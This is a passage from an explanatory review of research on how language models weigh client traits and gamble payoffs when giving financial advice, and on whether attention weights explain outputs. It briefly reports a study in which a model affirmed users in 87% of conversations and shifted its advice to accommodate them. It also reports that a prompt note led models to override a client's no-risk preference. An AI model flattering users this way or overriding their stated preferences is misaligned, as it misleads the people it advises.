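Relying on stated risk tolerance is less safe because people often state it inconsistently. In 2007 and again in 2009, households in an American survey chose which of four statements best described the financial risk they were willing to take. Among the 3,712 households where the same person replied both times, 41% chose a different statement the second time.

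Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Same Person, Different Advice*, used these answers to audit seven recent models from five companies. For 800 of the households, they asked each model what percentage of the household's financial assets should be in stocks, once with the 2007 answer and once with the 2009 answer, keeping all other facts at their 2007 values. Each pair of prompts is a counterfactual edit, but the size of the change comes from real people's answers, so the results show how much this reliance would matter in practice. Comparing the two recommendations measures the effect directly, without a surrogate.

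The recommended percentage moved by an average of 10.5 points for Claude Sonnet 5.5, the steadiest model, and 16.3 points for Mistral Large 4. These averages include households that gave the same answer twice; for households that changed their answer, the advice moved by 24 to 35 points. Asking a model the same question twice moved its advice by only 0.6 to 4.2 points, so sampling noise explains little of the difference. The swings were about as large under three rewordings of the prompt, including one with an instruction to act in the client's best interest.

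The effect of the answer depended on age. For 100 other households, Bakshi and colleagues used a finer scale and tried every rating from 0 to 10. Each extra point raised the recommended share of stocks by 8.4 percentage points for clients under 40 and by 5.2 for those aged 60 or over. At a rating of 10, the models recommended 85% stocks for the younger group and 55% for the older group. At a rating of 0, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash recommended no stocks for all 100 clients, whatever their age. A single importance share for age would hide the fact that age has no effect on these two models' advice to the most cautious clients and a large effect on advice to the boldest.

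Some movement is reasonable, because a changed answer may reflect a changed attitude. Bakshi and colleagues estimate how much is justified using classical test theory, which treats an answer as a true attitude plus random error. The correlation between the 2007 and 2009 answers was 0.47, which they take as the answer's reliability, ρ. The household's age, finances and other facts predicted a share R² = 0.21 of the variation in answers. The weight that an adviser should give to the part of the answer that those facts don't predict is

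λ = (ρ − R²) / (1 − R²) = (0.47 − 0.21) / (1 − 0.21) = 0.33

If the facts suggest that a client is at level 2 and she ticks level 3, the best estimate of her attitude is therefore 2.33, and the advice should move a third as far as it would for a perfectly reliable answer. To measure how far advice moves when an answer is treated as reliable, Bakshi and colleagues added a line telling the models that answers to this question are very reliable. Five models responded to the answer about as strongly without this line as with it. Without it, Claude Haiku 5.5 responded 89% as strongly and Claude Sonnet 5.5 responded 77% as strongly. By this measure, the models' advice moved 2.4 to 3.3 times as much as it should have.

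That figure depends on more assumptions than the swings do. One is that a model's response under the "very reliable" line is its response to the client's true attitude, which nobody can check from the outside. Another is that every change between 2007 and 2009 was error, although a financial crisis came between the two interviews and some people must really have become more cautious. With an assumed reliability of 0.8, six models still moved 1.3 to 1.5 times as much as the benchmark, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 was statistically indistinguishable from it. The crisis doesn't explain the swings themselves, since answers given six months apart in a calmer period moved advice by 11 to 18 points.

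Bakshi and colleagues then tried the opposite note, saying that about four in ten people choose a different statement when asked again. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Grok 4.7 and Mistral Large 4 then responded to the answer only 37% to 46% as strongly as before, while GPT-6.1 Sol responded 91% as strongly. The weight shifted mostly to age. For Mistral Large 4, the standard deviation in advice due to age doubled from 8 to 16 points, while that due to financial assets barely moved, from 3.0 to 3.3. Measured as variance, as in a random forest, age contributed four times as much as before. One sentence in the prompt can therefore greatly change a model's importance shares, and a surrogate fitted to one prompt may be wrong for another.

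As a side effect, the note raised the average stock allocation from 4% to 22% for clients who had said they would take no financial risk, and lowered it by 6 to 8 points for those at the two highest levels of risk tolerance. The models moved everyone towards a middling portfolio rather than one suited to each client's circumstances. For a client who really wants no risk, this overrides a preference she is entitled to have.

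Asking the client worked much better. In a scripted test with 200 households, the client's new answer differed from her earlier one by one level. This moved advice by 33.5 points when the models replied at once, but by only 1.9 points when the script first had the adviser ask about the difference and the client say she had picked the wrong statement. When she instead confirmed the change, the models responded slightly more strongly than they had without asking. Real clients will be less clear than a script, and a model in real use may not ask. Still, the result suggests that the models can use information about how far to trust an answer when it concerns the client they are advising.

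### Prompts that people wrote themselves

Synthetic profiles list traits that people asking for advice often leave out. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 American adults to describe their finances to a language model and then request advice on spending and investing. The descriptions averaged 43 words, and only about a third included a dollar amount. Only 40% of the investment requests touched on attitudes to risk, the trait that dominated GPT-4o's advice to synthetic clients.

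Choukhmane and colleagues gave these prompts to GPT-5.2, replacing details such as age and income with those of simulated people. GPT-5 Mini then converted the written advice into dollar amounts. In simulations of whole working lives, women's prompts led to an average equity share 2.94 percentage points lower than men's. This gap might reflect differences in what women and men wrote, or the model might have treated women differently when they wrote the same thing.

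To separate the two, they took the 83% of prompts that didn't reveal the writer's gender and added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at random. Many prompts written by men therefore carried a woman's label, and the reverse. They then fitted this regression, comparing only simulated people of similar age, income and employment status:

change in share = β_D × (a woman wrote the prompt) + β_S × (the label says "woman") + group effect + error

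The outcome is the one-period change in the share of savings in diversified stock funds. Prompts written by women lowered it by 0.96 percentage points with the stated gender held fixed, and stating the gender as female lowered it by 0.54 points with the text held fixed. About two-thirds of the total 1.50-point effect came from the prompts, and one-third came from the model's treatment of stated gender. Each estimate has a standard error of 0.15, so the prompts' share could be anywhere from about half to nearly four-fifths.

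The 0.96 points may be justified, because women more often mentioned debt and safe places for savings, while men more often mentioned stocks and investment strategies, and a good adviser should respond to such differences. The 0.54 points are harder to justify, because the requests were otherwise identical. Life expectancy is the obvious reason for gender to matter, but women's longer retirements are, if anything, a reason to recommend more stocks. Labels stating the client's race had no detectable effect.

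No individual client could notice a shift of half a point, because repeating the same prompt typically changed GPT-5.2's recommended equity share by far more, with a median standard deviation of 6.5 points. The small size of the effect may also explain why Fieberg and colleagues found no evidence of gender discrimination, since 64 profiles per model are unlikely to reveal it. However, Choukhmane and colleagues cite a study by Foltyn and Olsson that found an average gap of 1.8 points across 33 models. The experiment by Choukhmane and colleagues measures only the effect of an explicit gender label. A model might also infer gender from a writer's style or from earlier conversations, and any effect of inferring it from style would count towards the two-thirds attributed to the prompts.

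### Human advisers

Human advisers also rely on stated risk tolerance, but apparently less than language models do. Bakshi and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Rumpf and others in which a language model's advice responded to stated risk tolerance about three times as strongly as advice from either professionals or lay people.

Features unrelated to the client influence the advice people give. In *Do Financial Advisors Have Different Beliefs than Lay People?* (2024), professional and lay advisers recommended how much invented investors should hold in risky assets. Both groups responded to the investors' traits broadly as portfolio theory suggests, but the advisers' own traits and portfolios also affected their recommendations. Professionals responded more than lay advisers to the investors' traits, and also to their own income and risk aversion.

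Baeckström and Matkovskyy's *Financial advice behavior* (2025) compared professional advisers and language models on the same invented clients. According to King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026), 190 advisers and nine models each assessed ten wealthy clients and chose among seven portfolios. The advisers tended to project their own preferences onto clients. The models did not do this when the prompt contained no personal details about the adviser, which is unsurprising because they had none to project.

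Most of the model set-ups were more cautious than the professionals and responded less to differences in the clients' circumstances. This seems to conflict with the threefold sensitivity in the other experiment, but both results can be true if models respond strongly to one stated preference and weakly to everything else, the pattern Ross and Lo found in GPT-4o. One set-up of GPT-5.2 closely matched the overall distribution of the professionals' recommendations. However, it could have given the riskiest portfolios to different clients, so the match doesn't show that it relied on the same features.

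*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found a similar match in live conversations, though not about investments. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5 and others with another participant. When advisers suggested an amount, the model suggested £36.7 on average and people suggested £35.9. Given the spread of the suggestions, the true difference could be as large as about £6 in either direction.

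When Maier and colleagues asked the model directly, outside these conversations, it instead gave all £97 to charity in each of 20 attempts. They conclude that the model came to resemble human advisers by accommodating the user's perspective. The chat logs fit this account, since the model affirmed what the user was doing in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers.

If this also happens with investments, a surrogate fitted to one-off answers could miss one of the strongest influences on the advice people receive. But Maier and colleagues didn't manipulate the users' opening preferences, and a conversation also supplies reasons and facts that a direct question leaves out. Giving the model scripted conversations that differ only in the user's opening preference would show how much of the drop from £97 came from that preference.

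## Payoff weights estimated from models' choices between gambles

The surrogate models fitted to client profiles start without a theory of how the traits combine, whereas theories of risky choice specify how amounts and odds combine and leave only a few numbers to estimate. If a language model's choices fit one of these theories, researchers can use the estimates to measure how strongly it relies on each payoff feature and compare them with estimates for people.

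### Recovering the weights

The method takes the earlier log-odds formula and replaces expected value with utility:

log-odds = τ × (utility of the gamble − utility of the sure sum)

The researcher chooses a utility function with unknown parameters, such as the one in prospect theory, and collects the language model's choices between many gambles with different amounts and odds. The researcher then finds the parameter values, including τ, that make those choices most probable.

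An adviser who maximises expected value recommends that the 62-year-old client take the 80% chance of $5,000 over the sure $3,500. The table shows the effect of changing one of that adviser's parameters at a time.

| Parameter | Maximiser of expected value | 1992 estimate for people | Advice switches to the sure sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent on amounts | 1 | 0.88 | Below 0.63 |
| Probability weighting (γ) | 1 | 0.61 | Below 0.74 |
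| Loss aversion | 1 | 2.25 | Above 1.71, if the client already counts the $3,500 as hers |

Loss aversion requires the extra condition because the gamble has no losses if she measures outcomes from zero. If she already thinks of the $3,500 as hers, the gamble becomes an 80% chance of gaining $1,500 and a 20% chance of losing $3,500. With loss aversion λ, its value is 0.8 × $1,500 − λ × 0.2 × $3,500, or $1,200 − $700λ. Raising λ from 1 to 2.25 lowers the value from $500 to −$375. If τ is 0.004 per dollar, the probability of recommending the gamble falls from 88% to 18%.

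A single recommendation of the sure sum can't show which parameter is responsible, so a study needs gambles with different probabilities to tell them apart. An adviser with an exponent of 0.6 and another with γ = 0.7 would both tell the client to take the $3,500. But the first would value a 5% chance of $100 at less than $1, and the second would value it at about $11.

In *LLM economicus?* (2024), Ross, Kim and Lo fitted utility functions to language models to test whether the models behave like people or like the rational agent of economics textbooks. They concluded that the models did not fully resemble either. Those models are now obsolete, but later studies use much the same approach.

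### How far the odds move a bet

*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the Cambridge Gambling Task, which separates picking the likelier outcome from deciding how much to risk on it. A coin lies in one of ten chests of two types, and the player sees how many there are of each type, with splits ranging from 6:4 to 9:1. The player picks a type and stakes 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 95% of their points on it, winning the amount staked if the pick is right and losing it otherwise. The researchers had 120 people in Xi'an play 64 rounds each, and collected the same number of games from each of five models.

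One benchmark is someone maximising expected points, who always stakes 95% on the more common type because every such bet is favourable. The other is someone with Bernoulli's logarithmic utility, who adjusts the stake to the odds. If the chance of winning is p, this person's ideal stake is 2p − 1, which is 20% at 6:4 and 80% at 9:1.

| Player | Typical stake | Response to better odds |
|---|---|---|
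| People | About 25% at 6:4 | Large increase |
| o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 | About 90% | Very little |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Above 60% | Little |
| GPT-4o | Below 50% | Little |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Below 30% | Some increase when the odds were good |

All five models picked the more common type almost every time, more reliably than people did. So they relied on the odds when choosing what to bet on, but hardly at all when choosing how much to bet. A model can therefore pass a test of its advice that uses yes-or-no questions and still ignore the odds when it recommends an amount.

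Li and colleagues note that, in people, failing to adjust bets is a marker of conditions such as addiction and depression. That comparison doesn't suit o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, because the instructions told players to maximise their points, and a constant high stake does that on average. The same strategy would be terrible advice for someone's savings, because a 95% stake at 6:4 has a 40% chance of losing nearly everything in one round. GPT-4o's steady, moderate stakes are harder to explain because they match neither benchmark. They stayed flat across 19 variations of the set-up, including prompts that told the model to play someone risk-averse or risk-taking.

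The strength of a model's response also depends on the task. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, gave six models 100 trials each of three tasks: flying a simulated drone through wind, assigning an urgency level to a patient, and dividing money among three assets. Each model rated the danger from 0 to 100 and made a decision, which the researchers placed on a five-step scale from cautious to aggressive. They fitted an ordered logistic regression, which extends the log-odds formula to answers with several ordered steps. Every model became more cautious as its own danger rating rose, but the models that responded most strongly in one task did not consistently do so in the others.

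### How cautious the models are

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, estimated risk aversion from choices between two investment portfolios. Each prompt gave the expected return and standard deviation of both, and the model had to answer with a single letter. The utility of a portfolio with expected return μ and standard deviation σ, both in percent, was

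utility = μ − β × (σ² + μ²)

where a larger β means more risk aversion. For seven open models, the researchers read the logits for "A" and "B" directly, using 680 pairs of portfolios in both orders. For five closed models they used 400 pairs in both orders and sampled repeated answers. None of the models reasoned before answering.

All 12 models had a positive β, ranging from 0.0031 for Qwen3-8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 8B. With the effect of option order removed, the fitted formulas give Qwen3-8B a 66% chance and Ministral a 31% chance of choosing a portfolio with a 12% return and a 35% standard deviation over one with a 6% return and a 10% standard deviation.

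However, a model described as risk-averse can be only slightly so. For small changes in wealth, multiplying β by 200 gives approximately the risk aversion γ in the portfolio formula from the previous section. (This γ is unrelated to probability weighting.) The models' γ then ranges from about 0.6 to 2.3. With the stock returns assumed there, the formula recommends putting everything into stocks for any γ below about 1.5, which includes nine of the 12 models. Buchanan and Foster tested no people, so their estimates show how the models differ from each other, and only this rough conversion links them to human investors.

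Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) found in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* that many recent models were close to risk-neutral. Their basic gamble paid 20 tokens or nothing with equal chances. They offered models a choice between this gamble and sure amounts from 5 to 15 tokens, 50 times for each amount, and estimated where each model switched from the gamble to the sure amount. A model that maximises expected value would choose the gamble over 9 tokens and be indifferent at 10, so they treat an estimate of about 9.5 as neutral. Estimates for OpenAI's full-size models rose towards this value over time, from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6.

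This study also had no human participants, but the 1992 prospect-theory formulas imply that a typical person would switch at about 7.5 tokens. GPT-4.1 was close to that estimate, and its successors are further from it. This fits Ge and colleagues' comparison of 20 models with 360 people, in which the reasoning models behaved like expected-value maximisers.

Some models became more cautious when the prompt said the tokens would go to a person and asked the models to estimate what that person would want. This prompt is closer to a request for advice than the one in which the model plays for itself.

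| Model | Switching point for itself | For a person |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.50 | 9.48 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 |

When choosing for someone else, Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 5 come close to the typical person's 7.5. GPT-5.6 Sol's choices do not depend on who receives the tokens. Which model is the better adviser depends on whether the client wants advice that respects her own caution or maximises her expected winnings. Weights estimated from a model's choices for itself would not show this difference between the models.

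The two studies seem to reach different conclusions about whether models are risk-averse. This is partly because they tested different models, but both included Qwen3-8B. It was mildly risk-averse about portfolios, whereas its switching points for gambles in dollars stayed within 4% of the expected value. Having to answer quickly probably doesn't explain the difference, because the portfolio prompts stated the expected return, so the model had nothing to calculate. The investment setting may matter more. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which are risk-neutral in gambles for tokens, were strongly risk-averse when Mikaelson and colleagues asked them to choose a fund for teachers' pensions. Models' training data presumably contains far more advice about cautious investing than about tokens.

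Sun and colleagues also tested 100 people on the same three tasks as the models. They summarised each participant's attitude by the average height of the fitted curve, from 1 (cautious) to 5 (aggressive). People ranged widely, while the six models fell in a narrow band. The researchers suggest that training on human feedback averages out human variety, but they didn't test any models from before that training. The comparison also exaggerates the difference. If attitudes follow a bell curve, six people picked at random will span on average only about half the range of 100 people. Each person also had at most 15 minutes per task, and noise in the estimates would spread the human scores further.

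### When the utility function doesn't fit

A fitted parameter describes a model only if the utility function fits the model's choices and the parameter keeps its value when the questions change. Fitting produces an estimate of risk aversion even for a model that answers "A" every time, and a reader cannot tell from the estimate alone that the model never used the payoffs.

The parameters from the Cambridge Gambling Task show how serious this can be. Li and colleagues concluded that all five models distort probabilities more than people do. Apart from a term for favouring one type of chest, their formula turns the true share r of a type into

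r^a / (r^a + (1 − r)^a)

and uses the result for two purposes: the probability that the player picks that type, and the player's belief that it will win. The median a was 3.1 for people and between 4.8 and 5.0 for the models, where 5 was the highest value allowed. At 6:4, an a of 5 turns 60% into 88%. But a player who knows that the chance is exactly 60%, and sensibly picks the commoner type every time, would also get a very high a. The models' "distortion" may be nothing more than consistently good choices.

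The median risk-aversion parameter was 6.4 for people and 693 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, but in the published formula this difference has almost no effect on a player with the starting score of 100 points. With all of Gemini's median values, the formula favours a stake of 75% at 6:4, whereas Gemini typically staked less than 30%. Unless the fitting used a different formula from the published one, the parameters don't describe Gemini's behaviour.

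Fitted parameters also depend on the task, as the earlier estimates for people showed. In another game, Li and colleagues had players learn from experience which of four card decks paid best. The human medians were 0.31 for the exponent on amounts and 0.59 for loss aversion, compared with 0.88 and 2.25 in the 1992 study. Taken literally, a loss aversion of 0.59 means that losses count less than gains. With a loss aversion of 1.87, DeepSeek-R1 looks far more loss-averse than people in this game, but less so than the students in the 1992 study.

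Buchanan and Foster's formula explained 89% to 98% of the variation in log-odds for the open models. The fit was looser for the closed models, with a pseudo-R² (a rough counterpart of the same measure) as low as 0.43 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The formula explained 91% of the variation for Gemma 2 9B, but in a study of that model's activations, covered in a later section, neither expected utility nor prospect theory fitted its choices. A utility function can therefore fit choices between portfolios described by a mean and a standard deviation but not choices between gambles described by amounts and odds.

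Two 2025 papers suggest that poor fit is common. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* fitted several utility functions and found that instruction-tuned models were consistent with some of them. Models that had not yet been instruction-tuned, and models trained further on human preferences, deviated more from all of them. *Prospect Theory Fails for LLMs* replaced numerical odds with words such as "maybe" and concluded that prospect theory doesn't describe models reliably, especially when the wording of the uncertainty varies. Clients seldom state their chances as percentages, which seriously limits the use of weights estimated from numerical gambles.

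### When the weights move

Payoff weights that fit a model's choices on one set of questions may not fit its choices on another, so Buchanan and Foster checked that the models chose consistently before estimating anything. The models always chose a portfolio that had both a higher return and a lower risk, and they rarely ranked three portfolios in a circle, with A above B, B above C, and C above A. Both results are expected if the models rely on the payoff features in a consistent order.

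The strength of the preferences was much less stable. The researchers tested it by adding a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others, which should not have changed the relative odds of choosing between the original two. The average score on this test corresponds to a shift in those odds by a factor of about 15 for Gemma 4 31B, and by about 17% for Llama 3.1 8B, the most stable model. Such a shift changes the apparent τ and can reverse the choice when the options are close.

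Models also favoured the portfolio in one position when the two portfolios were identical. Buchanan and Foster argue that this has no economic consequence, because the client gets the same portfolio either way. But their estimation method assumes that the same advantage applies when the portfolios differ, which is why they average over both orders. For Qwen3-14B, the average advantage was at least 7 units of log-odds. At its fitted τ of 0.63, an extra 11 percentage points of expected return would have about the same effect. If the advantage is constant, order would decide many choices between different portfolios. Averaging removes the order effect from the estimate of β, but not from the advice given to a client who asks once.

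Later work offers a partial reply to the charge of instability. Mikaelson and colleagues reworded their token gamble in 68 ways, and also changed the order of the options, the answer format and whether the model saw all the sure amounts at once. The switching points of Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 barely moved. Claude Opus 5's moved by up to 1.46 tokens. (The paper's text calls Opus 5 the more stable model, but its own figures show the opposite.)

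The researchers suspect that this stability comes from calculating the expected value, which gives the same answer however the question is worded, whereas a judgement can vary. Consistent with this, older models came closer to risk-neutral when they wrote out their reasoning or saw all the sure amounts together, both of which make the calculation easier. If they are right, we can infer little from a switching point of 9.5 about what the model will do when it doesn't treat the question as a calculation.

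The estimates also changed with the size of the stakes. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral for an even chance of $5 or $15, but for an even chance of $5 million or $15 million, it would give up about 8% of the $10 million expected value to avoid the risk. For Claude Sonnet 5, this share rose from 10% to 24% over the same range. A bank that tests an adviser on small sums would therefore underestimate its caution with large ones. Because every gamble in this benchmark had even odds, the results can't be used to determine whether the caution comes from how the models weight amounts or how they weight probabilities.

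Sun and colleagues defend a weaker kind of stability, in which the models keep the same order of risk-taking across tasks. Five models did so in all three tasks, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the most cautious, through DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3 Max, to GPT-5.2 as the most aggressive. Grok 4 was the most aggressive model in the drone-piloting task but the most cautious in the other two, and the researchers report perfect agreement only after leaving it out. If the rankings were random, there would be at most about a 1 in 2,400 chance that any five of the six models kept the same order in all three tasks. The agreement is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, although dropping an exception after seeing the results is usually suspect.

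Grok's reversal may also come from the drone task. The wind in that task pushes the drone horizontally, but the measure of caution counts vertical moves as corrections, so the measure might partly reflect how a model steers around walls. The models also rated the danger only after each flight, when they knew the outcome. A stable ranking would help someone choose the more cautious of two models, but a client couldn't use it to predict how much risk either one will recommend.

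The best evidence that a fitted weight can be meaningful comes from models trained to have a known weight. Buchanan and Foster trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B to follow their utility formula with a β of 0.0001 or 0.0045, and the models' choices closely matched the targets. The method can therefore recover a known preference when a model follows the assumed formula, but researchers dispute whether models without this training follow it.

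### Attention as a regression weight

Economists sometimes call weights like these "attention". In this sense, someone gives a feature full attention if her choice changes as much as it should when the feature changes, and no attention if her choice doesn't change at all.

For the 62-year-old client, lowering the sure sum by $500 and raising the chance of winning by 10 percentage points both improve the gamble's relative expected value by $500. If a model relies on expected value, the two changes should therefore have the same effect on its log-odds of recommending the gamble. Suppose a regression over many versions of the prompt finds that the first change adds 2.0 to the log-odds and the second adds 0.5. Relative to the sure sum, the model then gives the chance of winning a quarter of the weight that expected value implies, so its attention to the chance is 0.25.

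An estimated payoff weight directly measures how much a model relies on a payoff, provided the researcher varied the features independently. It is unrelated to the model's attention weights, which describe how information moves between tokens.

A regression weight also doesn't reveal the mechanism behind it. A model that gives probability a quarter of its proper weight in every answer could have the same average weight as one that calculates correctly in a quarter of its answers and ignores probability in the rest. A group of people could reach the same average in a third way. GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen3-8B both have a switching point of 9.50 tokens when playing for themselves, but only GPT-5.6 Sol becomes more cautious as the stakes rise into the millions.

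## What attention weights show

Estimating the payoff weights in the previous section takes hundreds of answers. Attention weights are available after a single prompt, at least for models whose internals are public, and software can use them to shade the words of a client's question from light to dark. The darkest words are sometimes the ones the advice relied on, but it is impossible to tell when from the attention weights alone.

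### How a head computes its weights

Each layer of a model contains attention heads, which gather information from earlier tokens. Llama-3.1-70B has 5,120 heads across all its layers. A head turns the activation at the current position into a query vector, and the activation at each token it can draw on into a key vector and a value vector. How closely the query matches a token's key determines how much of that token's value the head takes.

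To measure the match, the head multiplies the query and the key entry by entry, adds up the results and divides by the square root of d, the number of entries in each vector:

score of token j = (query · key of token j) / √d

A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights between 0 and 1 that add up to 1:

weight of token j = exp(score of token j) / sum of exp(score) over all the tokens

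Finally, the head multiplies each value by its weight, adds up the results and passes the total on to the current position.

Suppose one head is working at the end of the 62-year-old client's prompt, just before the model answers "gamble" or "sure". The invented figures below treat each item as one token and leave out the rest of the prompt. The fourth column shows how much a token's value would add to the log-odds of "gamble" if that token had all the weight.

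| Token | Score | Weight | Effect at full weight | Actual effect on log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token of the prompt | 3 | 0.64 | 0 | 0 |
| "comfortable" | 2 | 0.24 | 0.5 | 0.12 |
| "80%" | 1 | 0.09 | 4 | 0.35 |
| "$3,500" | 0 | 0.03 | −2 | −0.06 |

"80%" adds about three times as much to the log-odds as "comfortable" but gets little more than a third as much attention weight. Shading the prompt by attention weight would therefore make "comfortable" look far more important than "80%".

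The weights also depend on each other. Without the first token, the weight on "comfortable" would rise from 0.24 to 0.67, even though its score would stay at 2. A word can therefore gain or lose attention between two versions of a prompt because another part of the prompt changed.

### From thousands of weights to one figure

Analysts who want a single attention figure for a phrase have to combine the heads and layers. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (Dangal and Shakya, 2026) averages over all of them, which can hide large changes in individual heads. If one head in Llama-3.1-70B moved its entire weight onto "80%", the average would rise by only 0.0002. Choosing one head avoids this problem, but with thousands to choose from, an analyst can usually find one that supports an explanation they already favour.

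Another method, attention rollout, follows paths through the layers. Suppose the last position gives "risk" a weight of 0.4 in one layer, and "risk" gives "comfortable" a weight of 0.5 in the layer before. The path from "comfortable" to the answer counts for 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. As *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence (AI) Analysis of Strongly Correlated Electrons* (2025) explains, rollout does this for all paths at once by multiplying the layers' tables of weights, after adjusting them for the information that each position carries forward unchanged. A related method, attention flow, treats the weights as the capacities of pipes in a network. According to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), attention flow agrees better than raw attention with scores based on removing words. But both methods use only the weights and ignore the values.

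Phrases also differ in length, so total attention and average attention per token can rank them differently. Suppose the three tokens of "comfortable with risk" have weights of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.03, and the two tokens of "80%" have 0.03 and 0.02. "Comfortable with risk" gets more attention in total (0.06 against 0.05), but "80%" gets more per token (0.025 against 0.020). Totals favour long phrases, even irrelevant ones. Averages correct for this, but they understate a long phrase in which only one word matters. The choice between totals and averages makes no difference when a researcher compares the same phrase, in the same number of tokens, across two sets of answers.

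### Weight without influence

One reason a high weight can have little effect, as the table shows, is that the token's value may add nothing to the answer. *Order in the Court* (2021) mentions a correction by Kobayashi and others that accounts for the size of the vector each token contributes. This removes tokens with tiny values, but not tokens whose values are large and irrelevant to the choice, such as one that only affects whether the reply is in English.

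The first token has most of the weight in the example for a different reason. Softmax makes each head's weights add up to 1, so a head with no useful token to attend to must still put its weight somewhere, and many heads put it on the first token. Researchers call this an attention sink. When Dangal and Shakya measured how attention falls with distance, Llama-3.2-1B seemed to give a token 100 places back 3.7 times as much attention as one five places back. The distant token was the first in the text, and they left that distance out of their analysis.

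An attention head can act as a sink and still affect the model's predictions. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found that in Pythia models, many of the heads whose removal most changed the probability of the correct token were sinks, especially early in training.

Information can also reach the answer indirectly. By the middle layers, the activation at a comma may already contain information about the "80%" before it, so a head that attends to the comma can pick up the odds without attending to them directly. Dangal and Shakya found some evidence of this. When the insertions reached back 80 tokens, inserting commas near clause boundaries hurt GPT-2's predictions about a quarter as much as inserting random words did. They think the commas help because the model stores information about the context at those positions. But they inserted the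 random words at random positions, so placement may explain some of the difference.

Low weights can mislead too. *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (2026) studied a model that uses similar weights to combine the outputs of its earlier layers. One source had less than half the weight of another, but removing it did five times as much damage. These weights apply to layers rather than words in a prompt, but in both cases a low weight may hide a large effect on the output.

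### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers have argued about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions since 2019, when Jain and Wallace published "Attention is not Explanation". They studied text classifiers much smaller than today's language models. They showed that attention weights correlated poorly with other measures of a word's importance, and they found very different sets of weights that left a model's prediction almost unchanged. They argued that if two very different sets of weights go with the same prediction, neither set explains it.

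In the same year, Serrano and Smith removed words in order of importance and recorded how soon the classifier changed its decision. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) reports that they got a better ranking by multiplying each attention weight by its gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in that weight, than by using the weight alone.

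In *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the network that computes them and altered each one freely. A trained model might never produce the resulting weights. They also argued that attention can be one explanation among several, so finding another doesn't refute it.

Much of this dispute was about the word "explanation". Both sides' results indicate that attention weights may suggest what to edit, but that finding out what advice relies on still requires making the edit. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) credits the dispute with moving researchers from looking at attention to altering individual heads.

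Researchers still disagree about whether attention explains what a model does. According to the 2025 paper on electrons, there is a consensus that attention maps provide at least one explanation, but recent tests on language models suggest that this explanation is often poor. In *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025) built cases in which they knew what a good explanation should highlight. They gave five open models passages that contradicted what the models remembered, for example that the Welsh football club Newport County has its headquarters in Ankara. A model that answers "Ankara" must have used the passage, while one that answers "Newport" relied on memory.

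They then checked how well the highlighted words revealed which source the model had used. Attention from the most influential head in the last layer removed only about 9% of the uncertainty. Blanking out one token at a time and measuring the change in the answer typically removed about 20%, though the results varied widely. When they instead chose a head from any layer by how strongly it favoured one answer over the other, its attention removed about 17% with one passage and 25% when the model had to choose between two. Attention is therefore more informative once another method has identified which head matters, but most of the uncertainty remains. In long prompts, the attention methods also favoured the earlier passage regardless of which one the model had used. If a client lists the sure sum first, this bias could make the model look cautious whether or not it relied on that sum.

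Dangal and Shakya instead changed the weights by adding a bonus to the attention scores of commas, articles and prepositions in every head of four small models. In the two models for which they give figures, this raised attention to nearby tokens of these kinds by 16% to 24%. Predictions didn't improve consistently. GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B showed no significant gain, OPT-1.3B improved at short distances and got worse at long ones, and Llama-3.2-3B seemed to get worse, although that result is based on two runs.

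They conclude that average attention mostly describes a model's processing and doesn't drive it. The experiment supports only the narrower claim that boosting attention to small words everywhere at once doesn't help. Particular attention links can still be essential, as they were in the tiny bracket-matching models.

Their other argument, that attention doesn't predict which models retrieve facts well, conflicts with their figures. Average attention fell by 92% in GPT-2, 90% in Llama-3.2-1B and 82% in OPT-1.3B between five and 80 tokens back. At 80 tokens, these models ranked the right name first in 10%, 58.5% and 84% of trials respectively, so the model whose attention fell least did best. But three models that differ in many other ways are too few to show whether attention predicts retrieval.

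Some researchers who study choice have stopped using token attention. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, call the human-like interpretation of token attention "tenuous" and instead estimate attention from choices by regression, as in the previous section. They asked 12 models to choose between standard and premium products, with or without a cue such as "this is a treat". The cues moved every model's choices in the direction expected of people. But in the ten models where they could measure it, a treat cue made the model both less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality in only 26% of combinations of model and cue. If each sensitivity rose or fell at random, the figure would be 25%. The choices involved no gambles, so the result doesn't show how models weigh odds.

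### A dog, an e-reader and a minute in the water

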